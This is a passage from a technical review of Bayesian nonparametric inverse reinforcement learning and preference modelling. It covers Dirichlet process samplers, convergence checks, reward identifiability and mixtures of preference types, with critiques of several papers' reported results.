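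Some researchers don't use groups. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes a method that infers a point in a continuous space for each user and makes the reward depend on it. In a toy test with four kinds of annotator, this method recovered all four, while a single reward model averaged them. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), each person's weights come from an unknown population, possibly a continuous one, and the model infers a new person's reward from a few comparisons.

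If people vary continuously, there is no true number of groups to infer. A DP can still describe such a population, but the number of groups it finds will depend on the amount of data. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) uses a mixture without interpreting its components as kinds of people. Its system chooses which two of six tutoring styles to show a student. It learns a mixture prior from earlier students' sessions and updates it over the 24 questions that a new student asks. With simulated students, it removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from showing random pairs. This was just over half of what the best fixed linear rule for each student could have removed in hindsight.

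Continuous methods need enough data to estimate where each person falls, though. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, with 50 or 100 labels per user, grouping users worked better than variational preference learning, a learned embedding for each user, or a separate reward for each user. They had to adapt the first two from language to robots, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. Using an embedding instead of groups also still leaves a number to choose, the embedding's length.

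Leaving the number open is most useful when the goal is to learn that number, or when a wrong guess would merge people with opposed values. It also requires a likelihood fast enough to evaluate many thousands of times. Someone who believes in a limited number of types but does not know how many can use a mixture of finite mixtures, as *Modeling Preferences* (2023) does for rankings and ratings. This model puts a prior on the number of types in the population, so a larger sample does not by itself imply more types. The number should be fixed when a budget or regulator limits it, as with exoskeletons. If the aim is only to predict choices, comparing a few fixed numbers on held-out people is simpler than using either prior, and a better guide than a silhouette score.

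## Running the sampler and reading off the number

A sampler for one of these models returns hundreds or thousands of groupings, which the researcher then has to reduce to a single number. Katupilla and Lakshminath's 2026 reimplementation of DP-based IRL is a useful example because it is small and well documented, and because several of its runs produced wrong results for identifiable reasons.

### What the sampler runs and stores

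The environment is a 10 × 10 grid with coloured objects and four actions. Its 16 yes-or-no features record the colours of the objects nearest to each cell. "Red-lovers" have a positive weight on red and a negative weight on blue, and "blue-lovers" have the reverse. Each type supplies ten trajectories of 20 steps. A harder test adds ten trajectories from "black-lovers", who seek black objects and avoid green ones.

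The main runs use α = 5, a reliability of β = 5 and a standard normal prior on each weight. Each run lasts 500 sweeps, and each sweep updates every unknown once. The analyst discards the first 100 sweeps as burn-in because their samples may still depend on the starting point. At any moment the program stores one group label per trajectory and 16 weights per occupied group. With 20 trajectories in two groups, it stores 20 labels and 32 weights.

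In each sweep, the program reassigns every trajectory to a group. It then adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each group's weights and accepts or rejects the new weights. These updates are a random walk, unlike Choi and Kim's, which used the gradient.

For the reassignment, Katupilla and Lakshminath follow "Algorithm 8" from Neal (2000), *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*. The algorithm draws m candidate reward functions from the prior. It weights each existing group by its size times the trajectory's likelihood, weights each candidate by α/m times the likelihood, and picks one option with probability proportional to its weight. If a trajectory is currently alone in its group, its current reward function must be kept as one of the candidates, a detail that is easy to get wrong. A sampler that discards it and draws a new one will usually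 lose a good new group one sweep after finding it, and will sample from the wrong distribution. The update rule printed in the 2026 paper omits this detail.

More candidates make the number of groups change more readily. On nine data points at α = 1, Neal estimated that matching one independent sample of the number of groups takes 5.2 successive samples with one candidate, 3.7 with two and 2.0 with thirty. The proposal rule that DPM-BIRL uses took 8.1, even with four proposals per data point. At 5.2, the 400 samples left after burn-in would be equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and a reward model with 16 weights per group would probably yield fewer. But every additional candidate means solving the MDP again, so thirty would take too much computation.

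### From samples to a number

The most direct summary is a histogram of the number of occupied groups. If 300 of 400 samples have two groups and 100 have three, the posterior probability of two groups is about 75%.

Group labels do not affect the histogram, but they do affect averages of the weights. Group 1 may contain the red-lovers and group 2 the blue-lovers in one sample, and the reverse in a later one. This is called label switching, and it happens because the model gives both versions the same probability. Averaging "the weight of group 1 on red" over such samples may give roughly zero, which matches neither group. *label.switching* (Papastamoulis, 2015) provides eight algorithms that reorder the labels after the run. This step is unnecessary for quantities that do not depend on labels (*Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units*, 2015), such as the number of groups,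 the probability that two trajectories share a group, and the weights that apply to one particular trajectory.

People usually want a grouping as well as a number. The most probable grouping is hard to find, because there are about 5 × 10¹³ ways to group even 20 trajectories. Wade and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian cluster analysis*, note that a chain often never visits the same grouping twice, so visit counts can't identify the most probable one. That grouping can also be unrepresentative of the rest. They recommend defining a distance between groupings and reporting the one with the smallest average distance to the samples. They also describe a credible ball, the set of groupings around the reported one that holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability.

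The result depends on the distance. Binder's loss counts the pairs of trajectories that one grouping puts together and the other separates. The variation of information is

VI = H(A) + H(B) − 2 I(A, B)

where H is the entropy of a grouping in bits and I is the information the two groupings share. Suppose the truth is two groups of ten. Merging them changes 100 pairs and has a VI of 1 bit. Moving one trajectory into a group of its own changes 9 pairs and has a VI of 0.23 bits. The merge is therefore 11 times as bad as the stray trajectory under Binder's loss, but only about 4 times as bad under VI. Binder's loss is more tolerant of small spurious groups, and an analyst who uses it will tend to report more of them.

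Balocchi and Wade (2025), in *Beyond point estimation*, show how far apart the summaries can be. They drew 600 data points from two overlapping normal distributions and fitted a DP mixture:

| Summary of the same posterior | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| Most probable grouping | 1 |
| Smallest average VI | 1 |
| Best average adjusted Rand index | 4 |
| Median of the histogram | 7 |
| Smallest average Binder's loss | 59 |

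None of these numbers is two. Balocchi and Wade's method summarises the posterior with several groupings, each weighted by the share of samples closest to it. Here it returned two groupings, one with a single group and one with two, which is a fair description of data that barely separate. Anyone who reports "the number of groups" from a DP model should state which summary they used.

### Two types, and answers from two to four

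Katupilla and Lakshminath report the chain's final state and score it with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. They also scale the true and learned weight vectors to length 1 and measure the distance from each true vector to the nearest learned one. The cosines below follow from those distances.

| Run with two true types | Sweeps | Groups | ARI | Weight error | Cosine |
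|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, α = 5 | 500 | 2 | 1.000 | 1.355 | 0.08 |
| α = 1, 3 or 5 | 300 | 3 | 0.458 | 1.054 | 0.44 |
| α = 7 | 300 | 4 | 0.667 | 1.055 | 0.44 |
| α = 10 | 300 | 4 | 0.547 | 1.054 | 0.44 |
| α = 5, noise of 0.001 | 300 | 4 | 0.547 | 1.161 | 0.33 |
| One reward for everybody | n/a | 1 | 0.000 | 1.194 | 0.29 |

The main run succeeded at grouping the trajectories. At α = 5, the prior probability of exactly two groups among 20 trajectories is about 1 in 2,400, so the data had to outweigh a prior that strongly favored more groups.

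With the same α and noise, the 300-sweep runs ended with three groups. These were not the two true groups with one split in two, because even the most even split would score 0.73. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the chain needs more than 300 sweeps to escape an intermediate grouping. But they also report that the main run had settled on two groups by about sweep 250, so the runs must have differed in something besides length, such as the random seed. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence, since another might still be stuck at sweep 500. The 100-sweep burn-in was also too short for the main run, because a histogram of sweeps 101 to 500 would include roughly 150 samples from before the chain settled.

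The agreement between the runs with α = 1, 3 and 5 is also less reassuring than it looks, because all three used the same seed and may have followed nearly the same path.

### The right groups with the wrong rewards

For two vectors of length 1, the distance d and the cosine of the angle between them are related by

cos θ = 1 − d²/2

An error of 0 means the learned and true weight vectors point in the same direction, 1.414 means they are at right angles, and 2 means they point in opposite directions. The main run's error of 1.355 corresponds to a cosine of 0.08, or an angle of about 85 degrees, so the learned weights were almost unrelated to the true ones. Two weight vectors drawn at random from the prior would have an average error of about 1.30, which is slightly better.

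Katupilla and Lakshminath nevertheless state that the run recovered the weights on red and blue accurately and gave the other 14 features weights near zero. If it had, the error would be close to 0. The statement about blue is doubtful because they also report that their default grid contains no blue objects, so the demonstrations could not reveal a weight on blue. The lack of blue objects explains only part of the error. If the true weights on red and blue are equally large, a sampler that left blue at zero and got everything else right would have an error of 0.77.

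The baseline, maximum entropy IRL with one reward for all 20 trajectories, scored 1.194. The comparison is not quite fair, because the baseline is measured against whichever true type is nearer, while the DP model is measured against both. Still, these figures show no sign that finding the right groups led to better weights. The runs with three or four groups had lower errors than the main run, partly because the measure uses the nearest learned vector and more groups provide more candidates.

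The weights may have moved too little. In 300 sweeps with noise of 0.001, an unguided walk shifts a weight by about 0.02, while the prior has a standard deviation of 1. The run with this noise level in effect chose among random draws from the prior, yet it had a lower error than the main run. Larger steps alone did not solve the problem, since noise of 0.1 gave an error of 1.097.

The grouping can be perfect even with such poor weights because one weight vector only has to predict the red-lovers' moves better than the other does. The sign of the weight on red may be enough for that. Katupilla and Lakshminath did not report EVD, which would show whether an agent could use the learned rewards.

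### Three types and sixteen processors

With black-lovers added, the ARI was 0.58 on the default grid. Since that grid has no blue objects, blue-lovers do little except avoid red, and their routes overlap with the black-lovers'. Katupilla and Lakshminath searched 20 random grids, found one with red, blue and black objects, and got an ARI of 0.48 on it. Raising α as far as 15 did not help.

They report that the sampler found three groups "in all runs", but they also write that on the second grid it had three groups only between sweeps 150 and 250, and kept merging blue-lovers with black-lovers afterwards. These statements are compatible only if having three groups briefly counts as finding three. We can't tell from the ARI whether the sampler ended with two groups or three, because a result with two groups, one that merges two types completely and one that contains exactly the third, would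 score 0.55, in the middle of the reported range.

The researchers also tried to speed up the sampler by dividing the 20 trajectories among several processors. Each processor ran a sweep on its own share, and the program then merged the results.

| Processors | Seconds for 100 sweeps | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.3 | 0.035 |

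With 16 processors, the count rose to between 16 and 18 groups, although there were only two true types. The merging step combines two groups only if all their weights agree to within 0.000001. But every accepted update changes the weights by around 0.01, so a group shared by two processors becomes two groups after a single update. Katupilla and Lakshminath identify this problem themselves. They also take the roughly constant weight error as evidence that each processor inferred its rewards accurately, but the error stayed between 1.15 and 1.37, which is too high to be accurate for any number of processors.

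They propose letting one process update all the weights while the others reassign trajectories. This would stop the weights from drifting apart but would not make the sampler exact. Under the restaurant rule, each reassignment depends on the current sizes of all the groups, so processors that work simultaneously use outdated sizes. Lovell, Malmaud and colleagues (2013), in *ClusterCluster*, avoid this by rewriting the Dirichlet process so that separate sets of groups are independent. *Accelerated Parallel Non-conjugate Sampling for Bayesian Non-parametric Models* (2017) describes a sampler that stores the group proportions explicitly and lets one processor at a time propose new groups.

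For 20 trajectories, a simpler way to use 16 processors is to run 16 complete chains. Nguyen, Trippe and Broderick (2022), in *Many Processors, Little Time*, caution that averaging many short chains reduces random error but not the bias from stopping too early. Each chain therefore still has to be long enough by itself.

### Checking whether the chain has settled

No test can prove that a chain has converged. The documentation of *PReMiuM* (2013), a software package for DP mixtures, recommends plotting α and the number of clusters over time, since label switching makes the parameters of individual clusters hard to follow. But a flat plot of the number of clusters can be misleading, because a chain may stay at three clusters while their members change, or two chains may both have three clusters with different members.

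Duttweiler, Klus and colleagues (2024), in *The Traceplot Thickens*, propose picking one grouping as a reference, calculating the distance from it to every sample, and plotting the distances. Chains stuck in different groupings will usually show up as separate bands. The standard numerical checks can also use these distances. The best known is the Gelman-Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be close to 1.

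The Gelman-Rubin statistic can be close to 1 even when the chains are badly wrong. Duttweiler and colleagues built a sampler for a distribution with three equal peaks, at −3, 0 and 3, that mostly jumped between the outer two. The statistic was 1.01 and the 14,000 draws appeared equivalent to over 6,000 independent ones, but only a seventh of the draws came from the middle peak, instead of a third. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) shows that the statistic depends on where the chains start and can fail to reveal a peak that none of them visits. Hastie, Liverani and Richardson (2013), in *Sampling from Dirichlet process mixture models with unknown concentration parameter*, discuss the same sensitivity to starting points in DP mixtures fitted to large data sets.

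### Moving many trajectories at once

DP samplers get stuck because they move one trajectory at a time. Suppose a group of 20 trajectories should be two groups of ten. The sampler has to move one trajectory into a new group, with a reward drawn at random from the prior, and then add others before it moves the first one back. Each intermediate state may be much less probable than either the start or the end.

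Split-merge moves jump over these intermediate states. Green and Richardson proposed them in 2001, and Jain and Neal (2004) developed a version for DP mixtures that builds its proposals from the sampler's ordinary reassignment step. A move in their version goes roughly as follows:

1. Pick two trajectories at random.
2. If they share a group, propose splitting it. Put the two in separate groups, distribute the other members at random, and run a few sweeps on these members alone to improve the division.
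3. If they are in different groups, propose merging the groups.
4. Accept or reject the whole proposal, taking into account how likely the sampler would be to propose the reverse move.

Jain and Neal (2007), in *Splitting and Merging Components of a Nonconjugate Dirichlet Process Mixture Model*, compared a version of the split-merge sampler with an ordinary sampler on six measurements of 74 beetles from three species. Both samplers started with all the beetles in one cluster. The ordinary sampler still had them in one cluster after 5,000 iterations, while split-merge found three clusters of the right sizes within 20. Under a different prior, the ordinary sampler found the three species almost at once but later got stuck in an improbable state with two clusters. It did better when each beetle started in its own cluster, so starting that way is an easy alternative to try before split-merge.

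Katupilla and Lakshminath list split-merge moves as future work. Jain and Neal's 2007 version would need some adaptation because it requires a convenient formula for each parameter's distribution when the others are fixed, and the Boltzmann likelihood provides none for reward weights. A programmer could propose the new weights from a normal distribution around a quick fit, since the density of such a proposal is easy to compute, but every split would still require solving several MDPs. *Speeding up the ordered allocation sampler* (2025) extends split-merge moves to priors on groupings other than the DP.

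Variational inference avoids sampling. In *Variational Inference for Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, Blei and Jordan (2006) use a simpler distribution, in which group sizes, parameters and memberships are independent, and adjust it to match the posterior as closely as possible. This distribution has at most T groups, but the prior has no such limit, so a user can raise T until the fit stops improving. In one example with T = 20, the result used five groups. On 5,000 news photographs with T = 150, it used 79 groups and took about four hours. A standard sampler would have completed 16 sweeps in that time.

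Blei and Jordan's method predicted held-out data almost as well as sampling did, but it has some drawbacks for counting groups. It can stop at a local optimum, so it needs several restarts. It also treats dependent quantities as independent, which makes its uncertainty about the number of groups hard to trust. Its fast updates rely on convenient priors, which a Boltzmann reward model lacks, so each step would involve numerical optimisation and more planning.

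### A procedure

For a problem of about the size of this grid, the following checks are affordable:

1. Run the sampler with the likelihood switched off. It should reproduce the prior, with an average of 8.5 groups for 20 trajectories at α = 5. This takes seconds and would expose the merging error, or a sampler that can add groups but never remove them.
2. Simulate demonstrations with a known number of types, in the same environment and of the same length as the real ones. Include a data set with only one type. Check that every feature with a nonzero weight actually occurs and that the types behave differently.
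3. Start several chains from different groupings, including one with everybody together and one with everybody apart. Compare the number of groups, the posterior probability and the distance to a reference grouping.
4. Double the length of the runs until the histograms stop changing and the chains agree.
5. Repeat this for several values of α, with new random seeds each time.
6. Report the histogram and at least one summary grouping, and name the distance behind it.
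7. On the simulated data, score the number of groups, the grouping (by ARI), the weights (by cosine) and the behaviour (by EVD) separately.

The main run took 134 seconds for 500 sweeps. Running 2,000 sweeps from each of four starting points at each of three values of α would take just under two hours on one processor, or about nine minutes on twelve.

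## Checking what the data can determine

A perfectly run sampler can still infer the wrong number of value dimensions, because different reward functions, groupings or lists of features may predict exactly the same data. Running longer chains or collecting more data of the same kind does not help. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Researchers now understand fairly well when a reward function is identifiable, but the number of value dimensions behind it is a harder problem.

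### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

As in the objectworld example, multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does adding a constant, unless the agent can make the task end sooner. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, a larger scale has the same effect as a higher β. Demonstrations therefore determine the product of β and the reward, but they determine the scale of the reward only if β is known.

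The third kind of change, potential shaping, is less obvious. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The bonus for entering a state cancels when the agent leaves it, so from a given starting state s₀ every course of action changes in value by the same amount, −h(s₀). All the actions available in a state keep their differences in Q-value, and the Boltzmann probabilities stay the same. (Adding a constant c is the special case in which h equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.)

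Suppose a driver can go from home straight to work or pass through a park on the way, with γ = 0.9. Setting h to 10 for the park and 0 elsewhere gives:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to work | 10 | 10 |
| Home to park | 0 | 9 |
| Park to work | 10 | 0 |

The direct route is worth 10 and the park route 9 under both rewards, so we could not tell the rewards apart however many commutes we observed. The original reward needs only one feature, arriving at work, but the shaped reward needs two, because a driver with that reward enjoys entering the park and values arriving at work only when coming straight from home. Potential shaping can therefore change the number of value dimensions without changing behaviour.

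Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a given policy. Their agent receives a bonus, of size λ, for acting unpredictably, which leads to a policy π much like the Boltzmann one. The rewards that fit are

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′)

where v can be any function of the state. With 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 entries, of which the policy determines 300 and leaves 100 free. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that the Boltzmann rule leaves the same freedom. If the reward can depend on the next state, it also leaves a further one, since reward can move between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the average stays the same.

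*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that economists had similar results earlier. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

This ambiguity does not matter if the goal is only a good policy for the same environment, so a low EVD there does not rule it out. It can matter a great deal in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues showed that a reward that depends on the next state can fit one environment perfectly and still take any value for actions whose outcome probabilities differ in another.

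### When one environment is enough

Many of the models described so far let the reward depend only on the state, which removes much of the freedom. Shaping must then change the reward by the same amount for every action, so the expected value of h after the move must be the same whichever action the agent takes. If only constant functions h satisfy this condition, demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant. An analyst can test this by subtracting each action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences. The condition holds if the rank of the stack (its number of linearly independent rows) is one less than the number of states.

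A grid on which every move leads to a neighbouring cell fails the test. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move leads to a cell of the other colour, so h can be 1 on white cells and 0 on black cells. This subtracts 1 from the reward of every white cell and adds γ to the reward of every black cell without changing behaviour. Adding an option to stay put is enough to remove the ambiguity.

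Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar condition for agents with a deadline in environments without randomness. Behaviour always reveals the total reward of each trajectory, up to a constant, but it reveals the reward of each step only if the trajectories are varied enough. When the agent can get from any state and action to any other, and the deadline is far enough away, this requires that the lengths of all cycles have no common divisor greater than 1. On the chessboard, every cycle has an even length. A program can check the condition in time proportional to the number of possible transitions. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values to build mazes in which it can stand still.

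In Choi and Kim's objectworld the agent can stay put, so unlimited demonstrations would determine the reward up to a constant. Unlimited demonstrations would therefore have corrected BNP-FIRL's error of treating colour 3 as relevant to the reward.

### What more environments add

When rewards also depend on actions, it helps to observe behavior under the same reward in different circumstances. An impatient driver and a patient one with the same values will choose differently, and the difference helps to separate what they want now from what they want later. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behavior under two discount factors or two sets of transition probabilities can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the two differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that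 this fails if shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can produce the same new reward.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a numerical test. For two experts, a matrix built from the transition tables and discount factors passes if its rank is 2S − 1, where S is the number of states. If the experts differ only in their discount factors, the test reduces to the one for state-only rewards, so a patient and an impatient agent on the chessboard would still leave the reward ambiguous. The rank is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how close the equations are to having extra solutions, since a matrix can pass the test and still give unstable estimates.

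Amin and Singh (2016) showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a researcher who can design the environments can recover the reward as fully as theory allows with only a logarithmic number of experiments.

Some value dimensions cannot be inferred from behaviour in any number of environments. Rolland and colleagues proved that if a variable evolves regardless of what the agent does, no number of experts can determine the reward, even up to a constant. For example, a driver may love sunshine, but if nothing she does affects the weather, adding 5 to the reward of every sunny state leaves her driving unchanged, so her driving cannot reveal that preference.

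Most recently, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied which data to collect. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, they measured how much of the space of weights remains possible after different kinds of feedback. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations ruled out the most, because each one implies that the chosen actions beat all the alternatives. With unlimited data, comparisons between trajectories ruled out more than demonstrations did. Their teaching algorithm first picks environments that constrain the reward in different ways, then queries within them that take little effort to answer. For the same total effort, it led to much better behaviour in new environments than spreading the queries evenly.

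Comparisons determine so much about the reward because they can involve trajectories that a good demonstrator would never produce. Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons between pieces of trajectories, of any length, determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, if the noise follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β. Comparisons without noise determine less. If someone always prefers x to y, the gap in reward could be any size, whereas choosing x 73% of the time implies a gap of 1 at β = 1. Inferring gaps this way relies heavily on having the right model of people's mistakes. In language-model feedback, people usually compare two responses to the same prompt, which also leaves an unknown constant in the rewards for each prompt.

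### One person's values add up to one total

Suppose that the data do determine one person's reward function. Her choices depend on the features only through the total, R(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) lists the features of option x. A model with a single feature, equal to R itself, assigns the same probability to every choice as a model with a thousand features that each contribute R/1000. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for the number of features K is

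P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × ∫ P(data | R) P(R | K) dR

The likelihood depends on R but not directly on K, so the data can provide evidence for one K over another only if the prior over reward functions depends on K.

In some models, the data cannot determine the number of value dimensions, K. If each of K features contributes an independent, normally distributed amount with variance 1/K, the total has variance 1 for every K, so the posterior for K equals the prior no matter how much data there is. If each contribution has variance 1 instead, the total has variance K, and large differences in reward count as evidence of many values, even though a person with one very strong value would produce the same differences.

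The infinite-feature choice model is a partial exception, because elimination by aspects depends on which aspects two options share as well as on their totals. But it still could not determine the number of features in the travel example.

If the features are fixed in advance and none is a weighted sum of the others, the number of value dimensions is well defined. Each reward function built from them has exactly one set of weights, and one can count the weights that are not zero. But the count depends on the choice of features as well as on the person. A driver whose reward is "short plus quiet" has two value dimensions if the features are "short" and "quiet", and one if they are "short plus quiet" and "quiet minus short".

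BNP-FIRL's composite features do not have this property, since "near colour 1" is the sum of "near colours 1 and 2" and "near colour 1 but not 2". Forbidding negation would make the description unique, as long as every combination of indicators occurs, but the descriptions of some simple values would become very long. For example, a reward for having none of ten nuisances needs only one composite feature if negation is allowed, but 1,024 terms, including a constant, if it is not.

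### What many people's rewards reveal

Data from many people contain more information, because people weigh the same features differently. Put their rewards in a table with one row per person and one column per option. If K features are enough for everyone, this table is the product

R = W Φᵀ

where W has a row of weights for each person and Φ has a row of features for each option. The rank of R cannot exceed K, so a table of rank 5 rules out four dimensions or fewer.

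The true number of dimensions can be higher than the rank. Data from four people can never reveal more than four dimensions, and if all the drivers belonged to group C, the rank would be 1 instead of 2. Comparisons also leave an unknown constant in each person's row, which can raise the rank by one unless the analyst first subtracts each person's average. Estimation errors give almost any real table full rank, so the analyst has to decide which small components to ignore.

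The rank is harder to determine from demonstrations, because each person's reward can have its own potential shaping, which may raise the rank considerably. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related problem in which one agent's reward changes over time, so time steps take the place of people. They search all the rewards that fit the policy for the table with the lowest rank. Minimising rank exactly is hard, so they use an easier substitute.

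They also give an algorithm that finds the exact minimum number of times the reward must have changed. It starts at the deadline and works backwards, extending each interval for as long as one fixed reward can explain the policy. This gives the fewest successive goals that fit the policy, although the agent may have had more.

### The same table with different axes

Even when the rank is right, it does not say what the dimensions are. Define two new features for the driver example by turning the axes through 45 degrees:

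u = (short + quiet) / √2 and v = (quiet − short) / √2

| Group | Weight on short | Weight on quiet | Weight on u | Weight on v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

A road that scores 3 for shortness and 1 for quiet has u = 2.83 and v = −1.41. Both descriptions give it a reward of 3 for group A, 1 for B and 4 for C, and they also agree on every other road. A and B have one value each and C has two on the original axes, while on the new axes C has one, something like "general quality", and A and B have two each. Axes rotated by any other angle fit the data equally well, and independent normal priors with equal variances give no reason to prefer one angle over another.

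A preference for sparsity, meaning few nonzero weights, rules out this rotation, because the original table has four nonzero weights and the rotated one has five. But another change of axes keeps the number at four. If the features are "short" and "short plus quiet", A has weights (1, 0), B has (−1, 1) and C has (0, 1). An Indian buffet process over people, with normal weights centred on zero, gives this table the same prior probability as the original. With more drivers, the sparsest description gives each driver in the two largest groups a single nonzero weight. If most drivers want both things, "short plus quiet" becomes a basic value, and one of the simpler tastes becomes a combination of two features.

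Requiring all weights and features to be zero or more excludes B's weight of −1. The original axes are then the only solution, apart from their order and scale, if each feature has some drivers who care about it alone and some roads that have it without the other. Suppose instead that every road has some of both, with scores of (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). Then "3 × short − quiet" and "3 × quiet − short" are never negative on these roads, and A's weights on them are 3/8 and 1/8. A would appear to have two values despite caring only about short trips. The Bayesian non-negative reward model for language models relies on a uniqueness claim of this kind.

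Requiring non-negative weights can also raise the number of dimensions. If some people like noise and others dislike it, one feature is enough when weights can be negative, but a non-negative model needs both "noisy" and "quiet". Even when the axes are unique, someone still has to name them, unless they come from a fixed list of named features.

### Groups of people and short rankings

Counting reward types is much easier when each person provides plenty of data than when each supplies one short ranking. A 40-step demonstration contains 40 choices that all come from the same reward, and enough such choices will separate any two types that behave differently, though the blue-lovers and black-lovers in the 2026 grid test behaved almost identically.

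Two populations can rank four responses differently yet produce identical data if each person ranks only two or three of them. In one population, half the people rank the responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. The other population is split evenly between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. In both, the partial rankings show that half the people prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, but only rankings of all four responses show whether they are the same people.

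Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give a general version of this result, adapted from a 2016 paper by Zhao, Piech and Xia. A mixture of k Plackett-Luce models over rankings of m options is not identifiable if

m ≤ 2k − 1

The proof uses 2k groups that each rate one option differently and are indifferent among the rest. In such a group, the probability of a ranking depends only on that option's position, so m numbers describe the group. When there are more groups than numbers (2k > m), some weighted sum of the groups' ranking distributions is zero, with weights that are not all zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different mixtures with the same distribution. Recovery is therefore not guaranteed below the limit, but because these groups are a special case, it may still be possible for particular data.

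Li and colleagues tested this with artificial responses, each a list of k numbers, where group c ranks the responses by the c-th number. When there were three or four groups and each ranking compared only two responses, their model sorted rankings into groups no better than chance, even with 100,000 rankings. Longer rankings fixed the problem. Part of the difficulty is that a comparison has only two possible outcomes, so no method can sort comparisons among k equally common groups correctly more than 2/k of the time. For four groups this limit is 50%, still well above the 25% from chance.

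The MoPLEx method makes short rankings longer. A language model writes extra responses to each prompt, and the method places all of them below the ones that people ranked. It then fits a mixture with a fixed number of groups by expectation-maximisation. To save computation, it evaluates a few responses exactly and approximates the others.

| Data | Groups | Options ranked | Correct group, MoPLEx | Correct group, best earlier mixture |
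|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 4 | 70.9% | 27.2% |
| Persona | 12 | 2 | 57.1% | 19.6% |

The groups in UltraFeedback are four criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty, and those in Persona are demographic profiles. Both data sets have too few options to meet the limit, which would require at least 8 for UltraFeedback and 24 for Persona.

The longer rankings probably do not explain these results. Li and colleagues prove that the expanded rankings make the mixture identifiable, but the proof uses how often people would put each extra response first. The method instead puts all the extra responses last without anyone having ranked them, so they add no information about what anyone prefers. The assumption that they belong last is also only roughly true, since a trained ranking model scored over 81% of them, but not all, below the existing responses. On UltraFeedback, the method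 predicted preferences with 75.0% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for the best earlier mixture. Without the extra responses it still reached 70.7%, so most of the improvement came from something else.

The Persona result is also higher than the comparisons alone would allow. With 12 equally common groups that all judge the same kinds of pairs, one comparison can identify the correct group at most 2/12 of the time, or 17%. The texts must therefore contain information about the group beyond which response won. Using that information may be helpful in practice, but it is not the same as inferring types from preferences.

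MoPLEx does not infer the number of groups, and Li and colleagues leave adapting that number to future work. On Persona, allowing more than 12 groups brought no significant gains.

### Disagreement or noise?

Many preference data sets consist of single comparisons with no record of who made them. Suppose 60% of answers favour x over y. Everyone might prefer x by a reward gap of 0.41, or 70% of people might prefer x by 1.78 while the other 30% prefer y by 6. Both populations choose x 60% of the time, but in the second, the average reward for y is 0.55 higher than for x.

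*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proved that anonymous comparisons are not enough, in general, to determine which option has the higher average reward. Standard estimation methods also cannot use these comparisons to determine how much people's rewards vary. A single Bradley-Terry model may fit many pairs badly because there are several types, or equally because people do not choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, as in the example of the trips to Paris and Rome.

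A single reward fitted to such data ranks options by how often they win, which depends on which options they were compared with. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, but medium ones win most often. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could change the ranking for 20% of 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys.

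Knowing that two answers came from the same person already helps. If everyone is 60% likely to choose x, then 36% of people will choose it twice when asked twice. In the divided population, 51% will. Shirali and colleagues use this difference to estimate the variance in people's reward gaps:

variance ≈ (P(x both times) − P(x)²) / slope²

where the slope is that of the choice curve at the average reward gap. They learn the first probability from pairs of answers to different questions, so nobody actually has to answer the same question twice. The formula is an approximation for mild disagreement. For the divided population above it gives about 2.8, while the true variance is 12.7, so it detects the disagreement but greatly understates it.

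The table below assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose.

| Data | Reward | Number of types | Number of dimensions | Named axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's demonstrations, one environment | Up to potential shaping, or up to a constant if it depends only on the state and the actions differ enough | One, by assumption | No | No |
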